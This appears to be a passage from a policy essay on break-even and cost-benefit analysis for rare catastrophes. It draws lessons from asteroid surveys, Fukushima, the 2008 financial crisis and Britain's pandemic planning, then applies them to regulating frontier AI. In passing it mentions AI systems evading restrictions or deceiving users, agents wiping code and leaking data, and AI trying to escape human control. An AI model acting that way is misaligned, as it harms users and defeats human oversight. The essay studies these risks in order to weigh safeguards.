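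3.06 in 10 million per year × 600 million deaths = about 184 deaths per year

Existing surveys would have found about three-quarters of these objects by 2008, leaving 45 expected deaths a year from those still unknown. Before any searching, the expected toll from all climate-changing impacts ranged from about 320 to 3,100 deaths a year under reasonable changes to the assumed death tolls. Geology and astronomy gave a fairly firm estimate of how often impacts occur, but the number of deaths in the worst cases was still partly guesswork.

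The team expected the remaining toll from impacts of all sizes to be about 300 casualties a year after 2008. More than half of these were people in the path of tsunamis, whom the team counted mainly as a measure of property damage. It thought perhaps only a tenth of them would die, which lowers the expected deaths to about 155 a year.

The team scaled an American value of a statistical life of about $7 million down to $1.6 million to account for lower average incomes elsewhere. A search that found 90% of the objects larger than 140 metres would cost $236 million to $397 million and remove about 90% of the risk from objects under a kilometre. Reducing casualties from 300 to 30 a year would be worth $432 million a year, more than the whole cost of the search. Counting only the 155 likely deaths, the search would still pay for itself within two years of completion.

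A telescope search reduces "risk" mostly by showing that particular asteroids will miss Earth. The remaining benefit depends on someone being able to deflect one that would hit, and the team assumed that decades of warning would be enough for that. Its cost estimate included the telescopes but not a deflection mission.

Congress adopted the team's target in the George E. Brown Act, which gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. In NASA's *2017 Report of the NEO Science Definition Team*, a new team revisited the search using a comparable cost-benefit method.

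### What AI has in place of a record

To apply the EPA's method to AI, an analyst would need a similar chain from cause to harm. Researchers can measure the first link, how fast AI systems are improving, much as the EPA could measure the growth in CFC use. But the EPA also had laboratory measurements of how chlorine reacts with ozone, and it had data on how sunlight causes cancer, because more than 500,000 Americans a year were already developing skin cancer. Nobody has measured how a given increase in an AI system's abilities changes the chance that people lose control of it, or how many deaths would follow, so analysts cannot use a forecast of AI progress to estimate casualties.

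The chain is more complete for some kinds of misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Trials can measure how much a model helps a novice, and past epidemics give some idea of how many people a disease can kill. But the number of people who would try is unknown, so an analyst would have to assume a level of threat, as with terrorism. A break-even figure based on that assumption would be harder to judge than Mueller and Stewart's, because people know that car bombs do not go off four times a day but have no comparable experience of AI-assisted attacks.

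The Moon's craters record past asteroid impacts, but there is no similar record of how often AI ends badly, because no other planet is known to have developed it. The closest equivalent might be a record of small failures, such as AI systems that evade a restriction or deceive a user. Asteroid researchers can reason from small events to large ones because small and large asteroids follow the same laws of motion and largely come from the same places, and telescopes can count the large ones directly. It is not clear that minor AI failures and a catastrophe have the same causes. A company might fix a thousand small faults and learn little about a system capable enough to hide a serious one. But a sharp rise in small failures could also be an early sign of worse ones.

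A good record of incidents would still help answer more immediate questions, such as whether a particular safeguard is getting better or worse. Before using it to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, researchers would have to show that small failures and catastrophes follow the same relationship between severity and frequency.

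## Three catastrophes that expert bodies underweighted

Governments acted on the estimates of their ozone and asteroid specialists. Other officials set aside warnings about unlikely disasters that then occurred, as with the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic in Britain. In all three cases specialists did much of their work out of public view, so the cases test whether distance from the public is enough to produce good judgement about rare dangers.

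### Fukushima and the tsunami of 869

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, belongs to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Its designers in the 1960s based the expected tsunami height on a single tsunami, caused by a 1960 earthquake in Chile, which measured 3.122 metres near the site. They put the seawater pumps that cooled the plant 4 metres above the sea and the main reactor buildings at 10 metres. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis from well-recorded earthquakes, and TEPCO used it to raise the expected height to 5.7 metres.

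Older evidence pointed to larger waves. In 869 the Jogan tsunami flooded the coast north of the site. Japanese researchers concluded from layers of sediment that massive tsunamis hit the region about once every thousand years (Acton and Hibbs 2012, *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*). At that rate, the chance of one striking during forty years of operation is about 4%. The yearly chance, 1 in 1,000, is 50 times the frequency that the US regulator's staff assumed for core damage from all causes.

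In 2008 TEPCO ran trial calculations for two larger earthquakes. One was a repeat of Jogan. For the other, engineers modelled the earthquake behind the 1896 tsunami, which had killed 22,000 people further north, as if it had happened off Fukushima. A government research body had said in 2002 that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along that trench. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) gives the results as roughly 9 metres for Jogan and 8.4 to 10.2 metres for the other. The larger wave could reach more than 15 metres as it ran up the slope, far above the ground on which the reactors stood.

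TEPCO asked the civil engineers' society to study the question, sent a team to look for tsunami sediment and left its defences unchanged. It gave its reasons in *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011). TEPCO said that no tsunami had ever started off Fukushima, and "therefore there was no wave sources model". It also said that the model of the Jogan earthquake needed more surveys, and that its team had found no sediment from the Jogan tsunami in the south of the prefecture. A spokesman told NEI Magazine that the company had run the trial calculation voluntarily and assumed severe conditions (*TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*).

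The objections had some force, because modelling a known earthquake in a place where nobody has recorded one is partly guesswork. But TEPCO treated the lack of a model as a reason to keep its old figure, and so assumed that the future would resemble a short record. The lack of sediment proved little about the plant site, since the ground there had been a cliff about 30 metres high until TEPCO's builders cut it down.

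The warning also reached the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government institute, demanded to know why a panel on nuclear regulation had not mentioned Jogan. According to TEPCO's own timeline, it explained the Jogan tsunami to NISA that summer. Acton and Hibbs say TEPCO did not report the 2008 simulations to NISA until 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about 13 metres hit the plant and knocked out 12 of its 13 emergency generators.

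NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament set up an investigation that interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. For example, NISA told power companies that they did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power because it was unlikely, and then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO was supposed to finish checking its reactors against new earthquake guidelines by June 2009, but moved the deadline to January 2016 on its own authority.

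According to the commission, TEPCO feared that new rules would interrupt reactor operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. To delay spending, it cited biased calculations to show that a large tsunami was unlikely, but also argued that such calculations were too uncertain to justify new defences. NISA kept its tsunami evaluations from the public and made no record of them, so outsiders could not check either argument.

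The commission's chairman traced the accident to Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority, and thought that other Japanese people in the same posts might well have acted the same way. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, is evidence against this. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had the same regulator. In 1968 its engineers interviewed local people and concluded that a tsunami would probably reach about 3 metres. They also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, however, and set the site at 14.8 metres without knowing how high those waves had been. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare the four plants that the 2011 tsunami hit:

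| Plant | Expected tsunami before 2011 (metres) | 2011 tsunami (metres) | Ground level (metres) | Emergency generators damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 13 | 14.8 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 6.1 | 13 | 10–13 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.0 | 9 | 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Tokai Daini | 5.7 | 5 | 8 | 1 of 3 |

TEPCO also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south, and had underestimated the wave there too. But the ground was higher, the wave was smaller and one outside power line survived, so operators shut the reactors down safely. At Tokai, builders had finished a wall around the seawater pumps two days before the tsunami. (Kingston, in *Japan’s 21st-century tsunami stones*, dates the improvements to about half a year before.)

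Acton and Hibbs concede that warning signs are much easier to spot afterwards, and say only that the wave "might" have been predicted with better practice. But even without a correct prediction, TEPCO could have moved some generators uphill or put them in watertight rooms. European operators had strengthened their plants after the French plant at Blayais flooded in 1999.

### The financial crisis of 2008

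In the early 2000s American lenders made large numbers of risky home loans, many of them "subprime" loans to people with poor credit. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world, often to investors who had borrowed heavily to buy them. House prices peaked in 2006. As they fell, banks could not tell which of their competitors would bear the losses, and in September 2008 the financial system came close to collapse.

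Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had described much of this danger in August 2005, at a conference organised by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He warned that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil, and that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks. He asked officials to prepare for a "low probability but highly costly downturn". The IMF and the Federal Reserve, two of the institutions best placed to use the warning, therefore heard it directly.

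Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, asked why the Federal Reserve was so slow to see the 2008 financial crisis coming. They analysed transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The Fed publishes these about five years after each meeting, so they are better evidence of what members believed than speeches meant to calm the markets. According to *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), which summarises an earlier version of the study, members still showed surprisingly little awareness in December 2007 that a serious crisis was developing. Economists later dated the start of the recession to that month.

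The members knew about falling house prices, bad loans and troubled securities, but they did not connect them. Fligstein and colleagues blame the committee's main tool, macroeconomic theory, which deals with quantities such as growth, inflation and employment and at the time largely left out banks. Someone using it would expect families to spend less when house prices fell, but would not see that banks on two continents might stop lending to one another because of the same loans.

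The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that a committee with different training would have done better. Rajan was an economist too. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1998 the Fed organised a rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose failure threatened the banks that had lent to it. VoxEU found that only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents from 1998 to 2008 mentioned it.

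The Fed was well insulated from Congress and the president, since its governors serve 14-year terms and it does not depend on Congress for its budget. It also had the power to set prudent mortgage lending standards. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, concluded in 2011 that the Fed could have stemmed the flow of bad mortgages by doing so.

The IMF watches the world economy and warns its member countries about risks. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2011), its own evaluators faulted it for failing to identify the growing dangers and warn its members, though not for failing to predict the crisis itself. In April 2006, shortly before house prices peaked, the IMF noted that few borrowers had defaulted in the past and said the effect of a slower housing market on banks was "likely to be limited".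 It also held up American and British finance as a model and told Canada that its cautious banks earned lower returns.

Iceland's banks grew from about 100% of the country's yearly output in 2003 to almost 1,000%. In 2007, a member of the IMF's board remarked that the country was working like a hedge fund, but the staff report still called Iceland's prospects "enviable". Iceland's three largest banks all failed in 2008.

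The evaluators attributed this failure partly to groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its basic assumptions unchallenged. The staff were mostly macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline themselves and that crises did not happen in rich countries. The evaluators also found "intellectual capture", in which IMF economists hesitated to contradict central banks that had more data and many highly qualified economists. Several senior staff thought that strong dissent could ruin a career. One staff member said it was hard to criticise the largest shareholders because "you're owned by these governments".

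In 2001 the IMF started a regular exercise to spot vulnerable emerging economies. It left out rich countries, partly because some senior staff thought it would be awkward to tell those governments they were vulnerable. Lack of data was not the main problem, since a new version of the exercise flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland when the staff applied it to data from 2006. But that test favoured the new version, because its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble.

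The IMF did warn throughout these years that investors might suddenly abandon the dollar. During the crisis, investors instead bought dollars because they thought them safe.

### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report in July 2024 that this belief was dangerously mistaken and that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

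The 2011 plan covered influenza. It concentrated on coping with illness and death, because the planners thought stopping a new influenza virus from spreading would be almost impossible. The government said in its 2017 public risk register that an influenza pandemic might kill up to 750,000 people, but that an outbreak of another new infectious disease might kill up to 100. By the end of 2023, Covid-19 had contributed to more than 235,000 deaths in Britain.

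Influenza was a reasonable first choice because it had caused four pandemics in about a century, and no coronavirus was known to have caused one. But two coronavirus outbreaks had shown the danger of other diseases. SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and MERS caused a serious outbreak in South Korea in 2015. Health workers ended both outbreaks by tracing and isolating patients, which Britain's plan barely covered.

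British officials had rehearsed for such a disease. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS in England and raised questions about protective equipment, quarantine and contact tracing. Eight months later a larger exercise on influenza, called Cygnus, showed that Britain could not cope with a severe pandemic. By June 2020 officials had completed only 8 of its 22 recommendations. Some of the work had stopped because the government moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

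The reports on both exercises stayed unpublished until after the pandemic began, but ministers and health officials had access to them, so a lack of information did not cause the failure. The inquiry found that officials relied on a single worst-case scenario for each kind of risk and gave too little thought to preventing it. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Advisers lacked the freedom to express differing views, and groupthink weakened their advice. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry that he had been part of this groupthink.

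The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, bringing in outsiders to challenge official plans, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and creating an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness. In January 2025 the government accepted most of the recommendations at least in part, and it held a national exercise that autumn. It did not commit to creating the independent body, so most of the people who judge the plans will still be colleagues of those who write them.

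### Why the warnings failed

The experts had different reasons for ignoring each warning, and the remedies differ too.

Industry captured the regulator most clearly in Japan, where NISA let companies write their own excuses and the companies lobbied through a joint federation. Industry matters less in the account of the Fed, whose transcripts suggest that members sincerely misread the economy. The pressure on the IMF came from governments. The British inquiry's explanation hardly depends on industry. A ban on officials holding shares in the companies they regulate would not have changed Britain's influenza plan.

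Lack of power explains even less. NISA could have issued instructions to TEPCO, the Fed could have tightened mortgage standards, and British ministers could have ordered a broader plan. The IMF is the exception because it can only advise rich countries. The United States refused its repeated requests between 2004 and 2007 to assess the American financial system.

The experts in each of the three groups shared a model that was based on past events and left out the disaster. Japanese engineers used well-documented earthquakes, financial economists used a period of few defaults, and British planners used the history of influenza. These records were accurate, but they were too short or covered the wrong events. A reviewer who demanded firmer statistics before acting would have made this mistake worse. The National Diet of Japan found that the country's nuclear rules assumed natural disasters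 would not exceed precedent, and the Japan Society of Civil Engineers later admitted that its members had been unable to estimate the scale of the tsunami.

Experts are also prone to the availability heuristic. According to Acton and Hibbs, Japan's nuclear industry focused on earthquakes to the exclusion of other risks. In 2007 an earthquake shook another TEPCO plant harder than its designers had allowed for, which probably kept attention on shaking instead of flooding. The Rising Powers Initiative adds that Japan's seismological agencies were preoccupied with a supposedly imminent earthquake in a different region, Tokai.

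Insulation from the public let these models survive, though it did not create them. When officials keep an estimate secret, outsiders cannot tell them it is wrong. In Japan the secrecy came partly from fear of the public. The commission found that a nuclear safety body hesitated to adopt stronger emergency measures because they might worry residents who had often heard that the plants were safe. Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give regulators time to think before they responded to public alarm. The Japanese officials had plenty of time but spent some of it avoiding the question of stronger emergency measures.

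### Would public pressure have helped?

Public pressure probably would have helped at Fukushima if people had seen the tsunami estimates. If TEPCO had published its figure of more than 15 metres in 2008, residents and local politicians could have asked why the generators were in basements. Nuclear power already had determined opponents who were willing to sue. The public might have demanded too much, such as closing every coastal reactor, but TEPCO could have met a more modest demand by waterproofing a few rooms.

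The commission also mentions that NISA knew about measures the US government had ordered for nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but never passed them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted them. A precaution against terrorists could have helped against a tsunami because both can cut off a reactor's power and cooling. A cost-benefit analysis that counted only protection against terrorist attacks would have missed this benefit.

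It is much less likely that public pressure would have helped before the financial crisis. The public had vivid stories, since by mid-2006 newspapers and magazines all over America were warning that the housing bubble was bursting. But millions of families were gaining from higher prices or easy loans and had little reason to demand stricter lending. Most people had also never heard of the complex securities that spread the losses. Some consumer groups did complain for years about abusive mortgages, and the Fed should have listened, but they were complaining about how borrowers were treated, not warning that banks might fail.

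In Britain, public pressure might have worked against pandemic preparation. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than officials had feared, and critics accused governments of wasting money on vaccines and drugs, so people who remembered it were unlikely to demand more preparation. Publishing the two exercise reports could still have helped by giving doctors, opposition politicians and foreign scientists something specific to criticise.

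In all three cases, scrutiny by informed outsiders looks more useful than mass alarm. Kuran and Sunstein wanted something similar from peer review, but reviewers from the same profession would often have shared the faulty model. The IMF had an internal review process, and some of its staff and board members objected to the optimism. One board member warned in 2005 that the staff's favourable assessment "merely describes the calm before the storm", but the IMF's published message hardly changed.

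### What three failures cannot prove

These cases are on the list because they ended badly. They show that experts can dismiss a true warning, but not how often this happens or whether it happens more often in bodies more insulated from the public.

An invented example shows why. Two agencies each receive 100 warnings of disaster, of which 5 are true. The first agency dismisses 4 of the true warnings and 90 of the false ones. The second dismisses 1 true warning and 30 false ones. A historian who studies only the disasters that caught an agency unprepared will find an ignored warning in every case, at both agencies. But the first agency misses 80% of real dangers and the second misses 20%. The historian also never sees the 65 false alarms that the second agency responds to.

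One could just as easily choose cases that support the opposite conclusion. In 1976 American health officials expected a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. White House economists who knew the ozone debate well supported a strict treaty. The members of each group shared a professional model, as the Fed's committee did, so a shared model does not always lead experts to neglect a danger.

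A better sample would start from the warnings. Researchers could choose a set of agencies and a period, such as every nuclear regulator from 1980 to 2010, and collect every written claim that a flood or earthquake might exceed what a plant was designed to withstand. They would record how strong the evidence was at the time, what the agency did and who could put pressure on it. Ideally, the people grading the evidence would not know how each case turned out. The researchers could then compare agencies that were more and less insulated from the public, industry and politicians.

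Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a failure. It would be better to count how often a natural hazard exceeded an official estimate than to count meltdowns, which are too rare and depend heavily on luck. If they counted only meltdowns, Fukushima Daini would be a success, even though the tsunami there was almost twice as high as the plant's owner expected. Acton and Hibbs mention four other plants, in France, India, Japan and the United States, where a hazard exceeded an official estimate between 1999 and 2011. Operators shut down all the reactors that were running, so these mistakes attracted far less attention.

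The IMF Independent Evaluation Office calls the IMF's exercise for emerging economies a success because it had rated every country that later asked for a rescue as moderately or highly vulnerable. That is encouraging, but a test that flagged every country would have achieved the same result. Judging the exercise also requires knowing how many of the flagged countries came through unharmed.

Warnings that worked would be hard to identify even in a good sample, because nobody can observe a disaster that a precaution prevented. The deaths that the CFC limits were meant to avoid are one example. At Onagawa, a large wave did test the defences, but only after the plant had been running for 27 years.

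### When the experts work for the companies

The parliamentary commission thought that industry had captured NISA because the agency lacked expertise. An AI regulator could start from a weaker position than NISA did, because the companies that build frontier AI have the models, much of the test data, and many of the people who understand both. To check a company's claim, the regulator may have to ask that company for help or hire one of its former employees.

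Such a regulator could defer to the companies without being corrupt. A young official facing a company's whole research department could easily reason as the IMF's economists did about central banks. Protecting the regulator from public pressure would not prevent this, and it might remove one of the few forces that counter it.

The IMF and the Fed mostly reassured people, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from inside the industry, including from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Company staff can be the first to see a danger, as TEPCO's own engineers were in 2008. The hard part at TEPCO was getting their estimate out of the company and persuading somebody to act on it.

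A law could require AI companies to report serious internal estimates of danger within weeks, even when the work is preliminary. A similar duty would have given NISA the 2008 tsunami results more than two years earlier. But NISA had known about Jogan since 2009 and still required nothing, so a report to a single friendly regulator may not be enough. Companies could send the same report to a legislative committee and to independent scientists, and outside evaluators with access to the models could look for dangers the company had missed. However, TEPCO ran its trial voluntarily, and engineers may stop making such rough calculations if they expect outsiders to read every one.

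Shared assumptions are harder to deal with. AI researchers read the same papers and often move between the same few companies. They could all be wrong in the same way, for example by assuming that tests on today's systems will reveal the dangers of the next ones. They could also share an exaggerated fear, as IMF economists did about the dollar. Hiring experts from several companies would protect a regulator against one employer's influence, but not against a belief held across the field. It would help to include people from other fields, such as security and accident investigation, and to ask some of them to argue that the main scenario is wrong.

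## Cost-benefit review of AI rules

An agency that takes a warning about AI seriously still has to justify any rule it writes in response. In November 2020 OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies in memorandum M-21-06 to consider the full costs and benefits to society before regulating AI. It also warned them against holding AI systems to a standard so high that the public could not enjoy their benefits. The memorandum applied only to "narrow" AI, which does specialised tasks. It excluded general systems that might match people across many fields or improve themselves, which are the kind of AI that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned about six years later.

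### Circular A-4 and unknown odds

Agencies use Circular A-4, OMB's general guide to analysing rules. OMB issued it in 2003 and rewrote it in November 2023, replacing the standard discount rates of 3% and 7% a year with 2%. In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the 2003 text. For an AI catastrophe within the next decade, the choice of discount rate matters far less than the catastrophe's disputed probability, as was also true in the ranking for Breyer's group.

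The 2003 text has only a short passage on harms whose probability nobody can estimate. It allows an agency to present "discrete alternative scenarios" without saying how likely each one is, along with any evidence that might help show which is most likely. If the uncertainty could change the conclusion, the agency should consider doing more research before making a rule. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), the law professor Daniel Farber agreed that scenarios are useful but complained that OMB had not explained how to construct them or use the results. His examples of unprecedented dangers included runaway AI.

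Suppose an official follows this advice for a rule that requires safety tests on frontier AI. In one scenario, AI stays under control and the tests waste $1 billion a year. In the other, the tests prevent a catastrophe. The official can simply describe both, but that doesn't help the reader choose. More research is sensible if waiting does little harm, and OMB thought it especially valuable before irreversible or large upfront investments. But a catastrophe is also irreversible, and it might happen during the research.

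Farber wanted OMB to direct agencies to formal methods for deciding without reliable probabilities. He also suggested borrowing the framework agencies used for uncertainty in environmental impact statements, because officials and judges already knew it.

### A rule that costs $1 billion a year

Break-even analysis would let the official go a step further without claiming to know the odds. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and the government values each expected death at $10 million. The loss is then $3.3 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the country's yearly output. For a rule that costs $1 billion a year, the calculation is:

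$1 billion / $3.3 quadrillion = about 1 in 3.3 million

The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 3.3 million. Nobody could pay $3.3 quadrillion, but the calculation is easier to understand for one person. Each American would pay about $3 a year to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 3.3 million, which is close to the price the government puts on the same reduction in risk for road safety.

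How easily a rule can achieve a reduction of 1 in 3.3 million depends on the initial risk, as with the dam inspections. The table shows how large the yearly risk must be for the rule to break even, given the share of that risk the rule removes. The lower and higher values of life are the ends of the US transport department's range, as reported by Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*.

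| Yearly cost and value of a life | Reduction needed | Yearly risk needed if the rule removes 10% of it | If it removes 1% | If it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, $10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| $1 billion, $7 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |
| $1 billion, $16.5 million | 1 in 5.4 million | 1 in 540,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 5,400 |
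| $10 billion, $10 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 |
| $100 billion, $10 million | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |

The value assigned to a life is the most disputed input but affects the result least. Using the top of the official range instead of the bottom changes the result by a factor of about 2.4. The rule's effectiveness matters far more and is easy to overestimate. If AI companies would have run nearly all of the required tests anyway, the rule's benefits come only from the few they would have skipped.

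The table includes only American lives. Nearly 8 billion other people would also benefit from the rule, and giving their lives any substantial value would lower every threshold.

### What economists would spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asked what share of its income a country should give up to make extinction less likely. Jones used Covid-19 as a benchmark. Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

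In Jones's model, a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI may kill everyone. Each extra dollar of safety spending removes less risk than the one before, and some risk remains however much people spend. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

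Jones then changed the assumptions one at a time. Halving the initial risk lowers the best share to 8.3%, and assuming that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk lowers it to 5.9%. Including one future generation of the same size as the present one raises it to 29.5%. Ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions gave an average of 8.1%. In a third of them, the best share was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did little to reduce it.

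These shares are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, but only half the risk can be removed, which is worth $50,000. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to $134,000. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of a life against one year's consumption, while the spending lasts for ten years. If both covered the same ten years, the baseline case would justify no spending. With the other assumptions unchanged, the risk would have to be somewhere above 2% before any spending was worthwhile.

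Many AI researchers would put the risk higher than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 of them in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though these estimates were not limited to the next ten years. A simpler calculation also avoids the problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $8,500. With a life valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction over the decade by about 1 in 1,200, or a twelfth of Jones's 1%.

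Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, drew on Jones's results in a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh mistakenly gave the average of the simulations, above 8% of GDP, as the baseline result, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that number. Leigh accepted that extinction involves Knightian uncertainty, but thought giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss".

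Leigh also explained why private companies and single countries are likely to spend too little on safety. A company keeps much of the profit from making an AI system more capable, but it shares the benefits of making AI safer with its rivals and everyone else. Governments have a similar reason to wait for others to pay. This strengthens the case for a rule, because some worthwhile precautions may be ones that no company will take by itself. It also means that an agency will undervalue the rule if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens.

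Shulman and Thornley applied the US government's usual cost-benefit methods to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost up to $400 billion over ten years. They defined a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, more than half of humanity, and assumed that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else. If the package lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At the low value of $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces that to $646 billion, still well above the cost. On assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

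The package as a whole passes a cost-benefit test, but AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the spending. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, whose likelihood can be estimated from past ones, unlike that of an unprecedented event. A pandemic about as bad as Covid-19 occurs roughly once a century, and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year.

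The AI measures have no such support. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on them would break even if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. They defended their estimate for the whole package by asking readers to imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claimed that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That may be right, but it is a judgement about all three dangers together. Much of the AI money would also pay for research, so the result is weak evidence about any particular rule for companies.

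### Accidents short of catastrophe

A rule on AI can also prevent lesser harms, which are easier to count. In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, published in October 2025 by RAND, an American research organisation, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger considered industrial accidents, attacks on the scale of September 11 and extinction. They asked what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to be worth their cost, which is the question break-even analysis answers.

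*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes possible AI incidents whose damage was estimated by comparing them with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The estimates range from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well below the level of a national catastrophe. Jackson expects many such incidents because companies are connecting unpredictable AI systems to networks that are already complicated. AI agents have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information.

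For incidents like these, the calculation is much clearer. If each one costs $100 million, a rule that costs $1 billion a year has to prevent ten a year to break even. A few years of good records could show whether it was coming close. If each one costs $10 billion, the rule has to prevent only one every ten years, but it would take much longer to establish whether it did.

An agency could therefore justify some rules without settling the argument about extinction. A duty to report failures or to keep a way of shutting down an AI agent might prevent enough ordinary accidents, such as deleted files, to justify its cost. Any protection against a catastrophe would be an added benefit. The approach works less well for a rule aimed only at the worst case. A precaution that matters only once an AI system is trying to escape human control would not prevent ordinary accidents, so the agency could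 not count those savings toward its cost.

### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Some disasters have never happened but are easy enough to describe. Under a federal terrorism insurance programme, American insurers already have to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. Officials specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of radioactive caesium in the car and the direction of the wind.

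*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending this exercise to frontier AI. One team would write a step-by-step story of a disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it occurred. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the total and commission another story.

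Suppose, with invented figures, that the underwriters estimate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the subway attack, which would cause $50 billion in losses, and a 1 in 500 yearly chance of an AI-caused power grid failure, which would cause $100 billion. The expected losses are $50 million and $200 million a year. A rule that costs $100 million a year and halves both expected losses is worth having, because it prevents $125 million in expected losses a year. An analyst who counted only past events would enter zero for both disasters and reject the rule.

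Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot cover events that nobody has imagined. The imagined losses also cannot be checked against real ones, since the disaster has not occurred. In their mathematical model, they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, so the errors make the total less precise without biasing it. But underwriters who read the same reports could all estimate too high or too low, just as the Federal Reserve's economists all worried too little in 2007, and more rounds of estimates would not correct that.

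The terrorism exercise is also a weaker precedent than it appears. Officials mainly asked insurers to estimate the size of the losses, which depends on things insurers know, such as the value of buildings and the number of workers nearby. The new method also requires a probability, and underwriters have no experience estimating how often people lose control of an AI system, as they do with factory fires.

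Detailed stories can also mislead. Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, so people who judge by the availability heuristic may think it more likely. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other and working on several kinds of risk at once. Both precautions should help, but underwriters still have to read a story before pricing it, so its details could sway them too.

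### Can a tiny probability justify anything?

The economist James Broughel has objected to arguments of this kind because a tiny probability of a vast loss can justify anything. Supporters of the $1 billion rule only have to assert that it lowers the yearly risk by 1 in 3.3 million. Opponents can make the equally untestable claim that the rule will raise the risk by the same amount by driving AI development to a less careful country. If the analysis includes both claims, they cancel out, and only the cost of complying is left.

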